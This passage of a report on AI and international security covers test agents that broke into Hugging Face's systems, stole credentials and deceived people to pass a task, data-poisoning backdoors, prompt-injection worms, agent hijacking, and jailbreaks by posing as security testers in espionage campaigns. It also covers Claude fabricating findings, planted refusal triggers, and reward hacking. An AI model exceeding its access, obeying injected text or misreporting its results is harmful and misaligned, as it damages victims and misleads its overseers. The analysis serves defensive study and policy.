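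The 8 per cent is not a general rate of misbehaviour. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Some agents had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible to solve without going out of bounds, and nobody had expressly forbidden them to deceive people online. Still, some agents did the same when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the behaviour is hard to blame on the set-up alone.

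### An attack without an attacker

OpenAI's test agents searched Hugging Face's systems for weak points, stole credentials and copied private code. The company's staff had to respond to the cyberattack as they would to one by criminals, although no person had intended it. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" at OpenAI, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

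The break-in was a safety failure as this report defines the term, because no hostile person caused it. But past frequency, the usual guide to the risk of accidents, is a poor guide here because the agents searched for rare faults as persistently as an attacker would. A company estimating how likely its own agents are to get out should therefore ask what they could find if they kept looking, as it would for a capable intruder.

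The same difficulty arises in criminal law. Schneier, a security specialist, asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI under the American computer crime statute, and how the case differed from the Morris worm, a student's experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. The courts convicted its author, Robert Morris, because he intended to enter other people's computers without permission, even though he did not intend to cause damage. On the published evidence, nobody at OpenAI intended unauthorised access. A prosecutor could more easily argue recklessness, particularly after the warnings in May and June, but the main offence of unauthorised access requires intent.

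### If the victim had been in another country

Schneier also said that the same break-in by a Chinese company's model "would be an international crisis". He is probably right, and the events of July suggest how such a crisis might begin. For a week after the intrusion ended, Hugging Face did not know who was responsible. A government in that position would have had to consider whether it was a foreign intelligence service, especially as Anthropic had reported a state-backed espionage campaign that used Claude the year before.

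Attributing an attack requires investigators to identify the machine it came from, then whoever was operating that machine, and then what the operator intended. In the Hugging Face break-in, identifying the machine alone could have misled investigators, because many of the commands came through a Modal customer's hijacked application. A government that struck back at that computer would have hit another victim. The name of an OpenAI server in the records was a better clue, but an outsider could have hijacked that server too.

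Knowing which model the agents ran on would not have established who was responsible either. Hugging Face thought at first that the attacker might be using a freely downloadable model. Anyone in the world can run such a model, so if it had been Chinese, that would have been poor evidence that China was behind the attack. Hugging Face was itself using a Chinese model to investigate the attack.

Intent was the hardest part to establish. The best evidence that the agents were trying to pass a test was in OpenAI's private records, and the public learned of it because the company chose to publish and to give outsiders access. Even then, some commentators suspected a publicity stunt, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, which was describing this summer's incidents generally. A foreign government would have more reason for doubt, because a state caught spying could also claim that a test had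 run out of control. An innocent explanation would be more believable if notice came before the accusation, through an incident channel such as the one Washington and Beijing announced in September.

### What the law of state responsibility covers

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which are widely treated as a statement of existing law, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Intent matters only where the particular obligation makes it relevant, so showing that the conduct was accidental is not a complete defence.

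Attribution in this legal sense is the main obstacle. A private company's conduct normally counts as the state's only if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, if it is using governmental powers given to it by law, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. The threshold for control is high. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that American funding and training of the Contra rebels in Nicaragua did not by itself make their acts those of the United States. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a foreign ministry, the break-in would not have been attributable to the United States just because OpenAI is an American company or sells to the American government.

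A state can still be responsible for its own failure to prevent harm. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the same court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had given no warning. The court never established who had laid them. Nothing published suggests that the American government knew about OpenAI's agents while they were inside Hugging Face, so such a claim would probably have failed. A claim would be stronger if a government learned of an ongoing attack from its territory and let it continue. States disagree about whether the duty to prevent such harm binds them in cyberspace or is only a standard of good conduct.

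The British incident is different because AISI is part of the British government, and a state is responsible for its own organs even when they exceed their instructions. No court has ruled on whether this also applies when an AI agent exceeds its instructions, but it would be odd if a ministry could escape responsibility by blaming its software. Britain probably breached no international obligation, because the attempts failed. If one of the agents had disabled a hospital abroad, Britain would have been much more likely to be held responsible than the United States was for OpenAI's far larger break-in.

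The law also limits retaliation. A state may answer a wrongful act with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps short of force, but only against the state responsible. If it misidentifies that state, it may itself be acting unlawfully, even if the mistake was honest. It may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack, and the theft of some test data and source code falls far short of one.

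Governments could agree on a stricter rule, as they did for spacecraft. Under a 1972 convention, a state must pay for damage that a space object causes on the ground if the state launched it or if someone else, such as a private company, launched it from the state's territory, even if no one was at fault. No treaty does the same for AI agents. Such a rule would be harder to apply to them because investigators can usually identify the state that launched a fallen satellite, whereas Hugging Face needed OpenAI's help to learn whose agents had been in its systems.

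## Attacks on AI systems through their data and suppliers

AI agents carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. AI systems can also be targets, and an attacker can often harm them without breaking in. Developers train models on web pages that almost anyone can write, and many governments that rely on a model get it from a company in another country.

### What an attacker can take, change or stop

Computer security specialists usually sort attacks by what the victim loses. An attack on confidentiality obtains secrets, an attack on integrity makes a system give wrong results, and an attack on availability stops people from using it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) apply this scheme to AI in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March of that year. They use "privacy" instead of "confidentiality", and for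 systems that generate text or images they add a fourth attacker goal, getting past the safeguards against misuse. They exclude flaws that cause harm without an attacker, so the taxonomy doesn't cover mistakes like the one about the Chinese ship's cargo.

Data poisoning and prompt injection can each serve several goals, while model theft is purely an attack on confidentiality:

| Technique | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
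|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | A secret phrase makes the model reveal private data | A secret phrase makes the model give false or harmful answers | The model produces useless text |
| Prompt injection | An email assistant forwards private messages | A chatbot gives a false summary of a document | A chatbot stops using its search tool |
| Model theft | The attacker obtains the weights or a close imitation | – | – |

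Prompt injection takes little preparation, because the attacker only has to control something the model will read. Vassilev and colleagues describe an email containing instructions for an AI mail assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list, so that the attack spreads like a computer worm. No defence they reviewed stops every such attack, and they suggest that designers assume some will succeed and limit what the model can do. For example, requiring a person's approval before the assistant sends email would make it much harder for the attack to spread.

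### Stealing a model

An attacker can try to reconstruct a model by sending it many questions and analysing the answers. Vassilev and colleagues call this model extraction. Researchers have used it to recover one layer of weights from commercial language models, along with an unpublished measure of the models' size. The method cannot produce an exact copy, and even an equivalent one would generally take an impractical amount of computing.

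A rival can still gain much of a better model's skill by training its own model on that model's answers, a method known as distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had distilled OpenAI's models. Distillation does not copy the weights, and it is debatable whether it amounts to theft or only to a breach of the terms of service.

Copying the weights from the developer's own computers would give a thief far more. A government that obtained them could run the model without the developer's knowledge and remove its safeguards with further training. It could also practise attacks on its copy before trying them on the original, because access to the weights makes the search for weak points much more efficient. Vassilev and colleagues leave such break-ins to ordinary cybersecurity, so their taxonomy covers only the less damaging form of model theft.

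### The experiment with 250 documents

Earlier studies of data poisoning assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of a model's training data, such as 0.1 per cent. If so, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to plant more poisoned text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute.

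The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in sizes of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained a short extract from an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They wanted to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger does. A poisoned model would write normally until the phrase appeared, then produce gibberish.

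To detect gibberish, Souly and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises as a text becomes less predictable. For a text of N tokens (words or parts of words), it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that a model gives to the i-th token after reading the ones before it. If every token were a random pick from 50 equally likely ones, the perplexity would be 50. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, it rose by more than 200 in models of every size. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

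The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poison made up 0.00016 per cent of its data. An attacker who needed 0.1 per cent would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. The trigger's rarity in ordinary text may also help the attacker, because clean data then does little to contradict what the model learns from the poisoned documents.

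Gibberish is a fairly harmless effect, since a user would notice it at once. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pre-training. In a smaller experiment, they took a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights and trained it to switch from English to German when the input contained a trigger. Further training on clean data slowly weakened that backdoor.

The researchers also tested more harmful behaviour, but only in post-training. Two older models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, learned to comply with harmful requests when the trigger appeared. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data for the Llama model grew a hundredfold. In practice, an attacker would need access to post-training data, which developers collect more selectively than web pages, perhaps by infiltrating a contractor that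 supplies it.

The figure of 250 may not apply to today's leading models, which have far more than 13 billion weights. Souly and colleagues tried only three numbers, and 250 was the smallest that worked, so the real threshold in their set-up lies somewhere between 100 and 250. They did not check whether a backdoor from pre-training survives post-training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. Teaching an agent subtler behaviour, such as leaking files only when it handles a particular government's documents, might take many more examples.

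Planting the documents looks feasible. Some publishers of training data distribute a list of web addresses instead of the texts. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on such a list and replace their content. A developer can catch the change by checking each page against a digital fingerprint the publisher took earlier, but this does not help if the page was already malicious then.

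Later work has improved the chances of finding a backdoor after training. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers published a method for recovering hidden triggers. It relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. The method requires access to the model's weights, so a government that only rents a model over the internet could not run the check itself.

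### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian news and propaganda, is the best-known suspected attempt by a state to influence chatbots. In 2024 Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign online interference, linked the network to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. This link suggests a Russian operation but does not prove that the Russian government directs it. The network has 150 domains and published about 3.6 million articles, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

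The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit group, concluded in February 2025 that the network was probably aimed at AI systems rather than human readers, according to Meduza (2025). The sites publish an enormous amount of text and do little to attract visitors. This fits the group's conclusion, but it would also fit a badly run propaganda operation whose managers judge it by the number of articles published rather than the number of readers.

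In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten chatbots. NewsGuard put each of 15 false claims that the network had spread to every chatbot as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request to write something promoting it. Of the 450 answers, 33.5 per cent repeated the claim, 48.2 per cent identified it as disinformation and 18.2 per cent were inconclusive. All ten chatbots repeated some of the network's disinformation, and seven cited its articles as sources, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet.

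Academic researchers who tested four chatbots later that year got a very different result. Only 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation. About another 8 per cent referred to the network's sites, mostly while warning that the claims were disputed or unverified. These references tended to occur when reputable outlets had published little on the subject. The researchers therefore blamed gaps in the available information more than manipulation. If only Pravda has written about a supposed incident in a small town, a chatbot that searches the web for it will find Pravda, whether or not anyone planned that.

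The choice of questions alone could produce most of the difference. Consider a hypothetical chatbot that repeats a false claim 5 per cent of the time when the user asks neutrally, 25 per cent when the question assumes the claim is true, and 70 per cent when the user asks for propaganda. An audit that used the three kinds of question equally would report an average of 33 per cent, while one that used only neutral questions would report 5 per cent. NewsGuard's figure is more useful for judging what a chatbot can be made to write, and the academic figure for judging what an ordinary reader would see.

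The two audits' results are much closer on how often chatbots cited the network. NewsGuard found links to Pravda articles in 56 of the 450 chatbot answers it checked, or about 12 per cent, compared with 8 per cent in the academic audit.

Neither audit established that the network had poisoned any model's training data. A chatbot that links to a Pravda article probably found it by searching the web after the user asked, and its weights may contain nothing from the network. Vassilev and colleagues classify planting false material in the sources a model consults as an integrity attack and discuss it together with prompt injection. A developer can deal with it fairly quickly by blocking the sites from the chatbot's searches. Removing something a model has already learned is much harder and may require retraining.

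The network's content might still get into training data through more respectable sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly cited the network's pages, and many developers train their models on Wikipedia. Judging by the public evidence, someone is probably trying to influence chatbots, but the effect on answers to ordinary questions was small in 2025.

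### DeepSeek and agent hijacking

A customer who adopts a model also takes on the weaknesses its developer left in it. On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. It included tests of agent hijacking, CAISI's term for prompt injection against agents.

Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those running on leading American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away login credentials.

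A buyer cannot tell from that ratio how large the risk is, because failure rates of 60 and 5 per cent would produce the same ratio as rates of 1.2 and 0.1 per cent. The rates also depend heavily on the attacks that testers use, so a model can look secure simply because nobody has tried hard enough to hijack it. In an experiment that CAISI described in early 2025, the best existing attack method succeeded against an older Claude model 11 per cent of the time, while a new method that testers had developed against that model succeeded 81 per cent of the time.

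The evaluation also suited the American government politically. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". *The DeepSeek Report* (2025), a blog post by the agency Winsome Marketing, objected that this rhetoric made it impossible to read the evaluation as purely technical, but accepted that the findings could still be right.

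CAISI has since reported a much better result for a model from a different Chinese company, which makes simple bias a less likely explanation. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that publicly available attacks never hijacked the model, even though the testers chose the most effective of 31 for each situation. GLM-5.2 resisted attacks tailored by software to each model for longer than the other models with downloadable weights did, but not for as long as the American models whose weights are secret. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers and warned that the results might differ on other services, which can add their own protections.

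Nothing in these results suggests that DeepSeek made its models easy to hijack on purpose. Anyone who could get an agent to read a malicious email or document could exploit the weakness, including criminals and governments hostile to China. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, which points more directly to the supplier's country.

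### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A supplier can also limit what customers may do with its model. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and the two signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. They then disagreed about its terms. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

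On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because of dangers such as spying or sabotage. The government also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company, even on non-military work.

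The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. One statute concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and the other covers the same risk from "any person". In August a federal judge in San Francisco found the designation under the narrower statute unlawful and held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim".

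On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the broader statute. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found ample support for the department's conclusion that continuing to build Claude into its systems posed a security risk. They accepted that a supplier's influence over its models can itself create such a risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed about whether Anthropic fitted the legal definition, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

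The government's argument applies even if Anthropic has not tampered with anything. A developer decides what its model will refuse to do and prepares the updates, and a customer cannot check the model's behaviour by reading its weights. If a model refused a task during an operation, commanders would lose the use of it, as they would in an attack on availability. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box" and Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable".

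On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Anthropic had also pointed out that the department wanted the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it.

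By 20 November the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case, so the September ruling stood. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The government and Anthropic are largely arguing about different parts of the usual formula for risk, which combines threat, vulnerability and consequences. The government stresses its vulnerability, because it depends on a model it cannot inspect, and the consequences of losing that model in wartime. Anthropic says there is no threat, because nobody at the company intends to sabotage anything. The government can reply that a company which openly refuses certain military uses is more likely to interfere than one that sets no limits. That would be a good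 reason to keep a second supplier and test every update before installing it, but a weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military. The judges' point about unpredictability is an even weaker argument against Anthropic in particular, since it applies to every company's models.

Other governments could apply the majority's reasoning to American suppliers. Most countries have no leading AI developer, and a foreign ministry that uses an American or Chinese model depends on a company that must obey another state's laws. International norms on supply chains deal with hidden malicious functions but offer little help to a government whose supplier openly changes its terms or withdraws its model during a dispute.

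## The espionage campaign run through Claude, 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. The campaign was misuse, because the group used Claude as a tool against other organisations. But the group first had to get past Claude's safeguards. Anthropic stopped the campaign only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

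### What the operators left to Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions". In the ten days after detecting the operation, it closed the accounts it had identified, warned affected organisations and passed information to the authorities.

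The operators ran Claude as a group of AI agents. People chose the targets, and the agents then looked for weak points, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. A person had to approve the move from scouting to a break-in, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on a break-in while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings.

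Anthropic estimates from the speed, number and pattern of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but it did not publish the calculation. The share also depends on what is counted. In one break-in, the operator accounted for between 1 per cent (2 minutes out of 242) and 14 per cent (10 out of 70) of the time, but made all the decisions to go ahead.

The estimate also seems to leave out the work of building the software that directed the agents. *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China* (Uren, 2025) reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said this took the most human effort. Klein thought that once the software existed, one person could do what would have taken a team of about ten. That fits the top of Anthropic's range, because if people do only 10 per cent of the work, each of them can cover ten times as much. At 20 per cent,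 each could cover five times as much.

### China's reply and the doubts about the evidence

A reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about the accusation the next day. According to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, Lin said he was not familiar with the specifics. He called such accusations groundless, said that China opposes hacking and fights it in accordance with the law, and rejected "smears under the pretext of cybersecurity".

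Lin did not dispute any specific evidence, but Anthropic had provided little. It said it had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible but, as The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) pointed out, did not explain how it had identified the hackers. It also did not name the targets.

Many security specialists were unimpressed by Anthropic's report. Companies that report an attack usually publish technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, so others can search their own networks for them. Anthropic published none, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using dubious studies to frighten politicians into regulating open models out of existence. The well-known security researcher "The Grugq" asked why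 Chinese hackers would need an American model if China was doing so well in AI.

Other critics noted that the group had relied on freely available hacking tools, which defenders should find fairly easy to detect. Uren replied that the novelty was in the software directing the agents. He thought the campaign looked more like a research project on using AI for espionage than a regular intelligence operation, and he would expect a research project to use ordinary tools.

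Anthropic had a commercial interest in the story, since it sells Claude to defenders and argues in its report that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also make it crucial for defence. But Anthropic also admits in the report that Claude's safeguards failed, which a company would be unlikely to invent about its own product. The general picture also has some independent support. A month earlier, the security firm Volexity had published technical evidence that a different group, which it believed to be linked to China, was using language models in its operations.

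The attribution to the Chinese state is the weakest part of Anthropic's account. Anthropic could see what its customers asked Claude to do, but it had to infer who they worked for, and it has not shown how it did so. OpenAI let outside researchers read its agents' records after the Hugging Face break-in, but Anthropic's report includes no such outside examination.

### One weakness helped the spies and another hindered them

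Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests. The operators got around this by falsely claiming that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Such firms break into computer systems with the owners' permission. Much of the work is the same with or without permission, and Claude had no reliable way to check the operators' claim.

Other models have the same weakness. Google reported that month that people had posed as students or researchers to get restricted information from its AI. Deceiving a model this way is an attack on it, so the campaign involved an attack on Claude followed by misuse of it.

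The sustained scale of their activity eventually exposed the operators. Thousands of requests to examine the computers of unrelated organisations for flaws looked suspicious, even though any one of them would have looked harmless. Claude's refusals had not stopped the campaign, and by the time Anthropic's monitoring detected it, the group had already entered the systems of a handful of organisations.

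A second weakness hindered the spies, as Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported login credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything Claude told them, which gave the victims a little protection. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In another case, the same sort of failure was itself the danger, when a chatbot's false output nearly sent American troops aboard a Chinese ship.

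Errors cost some attackers much more than others. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an error-prone agent has a 10 per cent chance of getting into any one organisation, and that the attempts are independent. A group that tries 30 organisations and would be happy with any of them has a good chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

An intelligence service that needs one particular target has a 10 per cent chance of success, and a clumsy attempt may alert the target. Uren therefore expected China and North Korea, which in his view hack widely and tolerate risk, to adopt automated hacking sooner than Western agencies with narrower aims.

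### From assistance to automation

Google has tracked how states use AI for hacking in a series of reports. These draw on misuse of its own model, Gemini, and on break-ins its staff investigate. In early November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) found that attackers had gone beyond using AI to save time and were deploying malware that used AI to change its behaviour while running. By May 2026, the group was describing the use of AI on an "industrial scale".

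The September 2026 report shows that states' use of AI was still uneven. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) reports that an Iran-backed group used AI to find email addresses and translate messages for its targets, while a group linked to China used Gemini at every stage from gathering intelligence to producing propaganda. North Korean hackers used AI to help steal cryptocurrency. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that two other groups linked to China were trying to automate the hacking itself.

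In November Google announced what it believes to be the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that found flaws in widely used software, wrote code to exploit them and ran that code with no person involved. The system overcame the obstacle that Anthropic had described a year earlier.

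This attack is poor evidence about states, however. Google named no government or group, and its evidence that the hackers spoke Russian came from comments in their code. The apparent targets were French media, entertainment and education websites, which could interest criminals as easily as a government. The finding about a state in the November report is more modest: a group linked to China was building an automated attack system, probably for espionage.

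Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives stronger evidence of automation by a state. It describes a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic links the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. AI agents did much of the work and rebuilt the group's malware whenever security products detected it. The hackers copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the software for a drone's vision system, so the operation may have had some military value.

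The methods have also spread to people with far fewer resources. Anthropic found criminals and a lone political activist using the approach it had first seen in the 2025 campaign, and it concluded that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. One Chinese-speaking group, which included at least two undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies in several regions. The group also collected material that matched the priorities of state intelligence, so it is unclear who, if anyone, the students were working for. A government that found them in its network could easily mistake them for a foreign intelligence service and respond accordingly. This risk of miscalculation hardly existed when only states could run such campaigns.

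The models' false findings hinder attackers less than before because many can be tested automatically. The students' group tested its attack code on its own copies of the products before keeping it. When developers fixed two flaws in the web programming language PHP on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Most did not work and were probably AI-generated, but an attacker needs only one that works. Automated testing helps intelligence analysts much less, because a claim about a ship's cargo, for example, cannot be checked as quickly.

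Google also counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI is a plausible cause of the increase, but one high month is not enough evidence to establish that.

None of these reports can show how common state misuse is. Google and Anthropic mainly see what happens on their own services, and may never notice a state that runs a model on its own computers. Anthropic also says it picked its cases because they were notable, and that they "aren't typical misuse".

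### Nuclear text as a shield for malware

In late August 2026 ESET, a Slovak security company, reported that a Russia-aligned group called UAC-0099 had planted a request for help with building a nuclear weapon in malware aimed at a target in Ukraine. The text had no function in the program. The hackers apparently hoped that the forbidden subject would make an AI tool checking the file refuse to examine the rest. According to *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026), the group usually targets transport and energy, and has passed targets on to Sandworm, a group of hackers linked to Russian military intelligence.

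There is no public evidence that the prompt planted in UAC-0099's malware disrupted AI analysis. ESET described an attempt, and evidently managed to analyse the malware. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) names no tool that the text defeated. Similar text had appeared in June in malware from a criminal campaign. An analysis quoted in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) found that it could make badly designed tools refuse, but was "not a magical bypass" and that ordinary detection methods still worked.

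The weakness is nonetheless real. In July, commercial models' safeguards had accidentally blocked Hugging Face's investigation, and UAC-0099 was trying to cause the same problem deliberately.

The attempt was an attack on availability. It resembles prompt injection, but it succeeds if the model refuses, so even a model that ignored every instruction hidden in a file could fail this way. A model trained to refuse more readily would be more vulnerable.

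### Whether stronger safeguards reduce both risks

There is some evidence that stronger safeguards help protect people from the misuse of AI systems. All the malicious hacking in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found none on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stricter safeguards against harmful hacking.

That result may overstate the benefit. Mythos came out in April, partway through the period the report covers, and Anthropic cannot count misuse it failed to notice. Hackers may also have chosen a less protected model instead, which would not reduce the harm to their victims. The automated system that Google described in November ran partly on models hosted on the attackers' own machines, where no developer can monitor the attackers or close their accounts.

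Stricter refusals have a more basic problem when attackers pose as defenders. Suppose that a safeguard blocks a share *a* of attackers' requests and a share *d* of defenders' requests. Let *A* be the damage that the attackers' requests would do if nobody blocked them, and *D* the value of the defenders' requests. The net benefit of the safeguard is

a × A − d × D

If attackers imitate defenders perfectly, the safeguard blocks both at the same rate, so *a* equals *d* and the net benefit is *a* × (*A* − *D*). Making the safeguard stricter raises *a*, which increases the size of the gain or loss but never turns one into the other. With invented values of 500 for *A* and 990 for *D*, blocking half of all requests produces a net loss of 245, and blocking all of them produces a net loss of 490.

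Better information about users would help much more. With the same values, a developer that could block 80 per cent of attackers' requests and only 5 per cent of defenders' would gain about 350. Some developers therefore limit certain models to organisations they have approved. Hackers have responded by stealing approved customers' access. The lone activist in Anthropic's report used only stolen access keys for a month, so his traffic looked like that of the keys' owners. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model.

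The two aims conflict most directly in tools that examine malware. If a security company switches off its tool's refusals, planted text about nuclear weapons no longer works, but anyone who gains control of the tool has a model without safeguards. If the company leaves the refusals on, attackers can trigger them to hide malware. A reasonable response is to treat each refusal as an alarm and have a person check the file. The planted text would then draw attention to the malware, though an attacker could still waste the staff's time by sending many such files.

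Monitoring avoids some of this trouble because it does not depend on the model refusing. It caught the 2025 campaign, and it can reveal that someone has hijacked an honest customer's agent. But it requires the developer to watch what its customers do, and a foreign government already worried about depending on an American supplier may not accept that.

A model that invented fewer facts would make incidents like the one with the Chinese ship less likely, but it would also have spared the 2025 spies a lot of checking. As long as a model cannot tell who the honest users are, developers cannot make it accurate only for them. The case for accuracy is still much stronger than the case against it, because attackers can increasingly filter out false findings automatically, while a doctor or an intelligence analyst often cannot.

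## The United Nations disarmament institute's classification of AI risks

The cases so far include a chatbot's mistake, a break-in by agents that nobody had sent, attacks through data and suppliers, and spying with an American company's model. Diplomats who want to reduce such dangers need a list that covers all of them. *AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023) has the fullest list that treats both weaknesses and misuse as international security risks. Ioana Puscas is a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous institute within the UN that depends on voluntary funding.

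### Purpose and definition of risk

Puscas wrote the study to prepare for talks on confidence-building measures. Governments would struggle to agree on how to prevent misunderstandings about AI without some shared idea of what could go wrong, so she mapped the risks first and left the measures to a second phase of the project. She interviewed seven experts and based the structure partly on a list of security risks for commercial space missions. She did not rank the risks because setting priorities was up to the people who would negotiate the measures.

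Given that purpose, Puscas defines risk by what AI might do to conflict and to relations between states. General definitions, such as the one NIST uses, combine how likely an event is with how bad its consequences would be. Under her definition, a risk counts if it could cause accidents or escalation in an armed conflict, leave states struggling to contain some other unwanted effect, or increase tension between them. An unarmed drone that entered the wrong country's airspace would therefore count, while a company's deleted database would not, however costly the loss.

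### Risks of the technology

Half of the taxonomy deals with risks of the technology itself, which Puscas divides into safety, cybersecurity and human–machine interaction.

Safety risks are unintended failures. Many come from brittleness, where a system works well within narrow conditions and breaks down outside them. An algorithm trained on thousands of pictures of ships may miss a ship in bad weather. Others arise because designers find it hard to specify exactly what they want. As an example of reward hacking, Puscas imagines a system that earns a reward for each military truck it detects in an area. It could learn to circle one small patch and report the same truck repeatedly.

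The institute's classification defines cybersecurity risks as deliberate attacks on AI systems and, like NIST, sorts them by whether they compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. According to the institute's report, attackers have the advantage. In a study it cites, several versions of one attack took an afternoon to build, each in fewer than 20 lines of code. Militaries also tend to run the same software on many machines, so an intruder who can take over one drone may be able to take over all the others that run the same software.

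In one of her scenarios, an intruder alters the categories in a combat drone's data so that the drone mistakes civilian buses for military vehicles. The system reports high confidence, the operators approve the attack, and the drone hits the buses.

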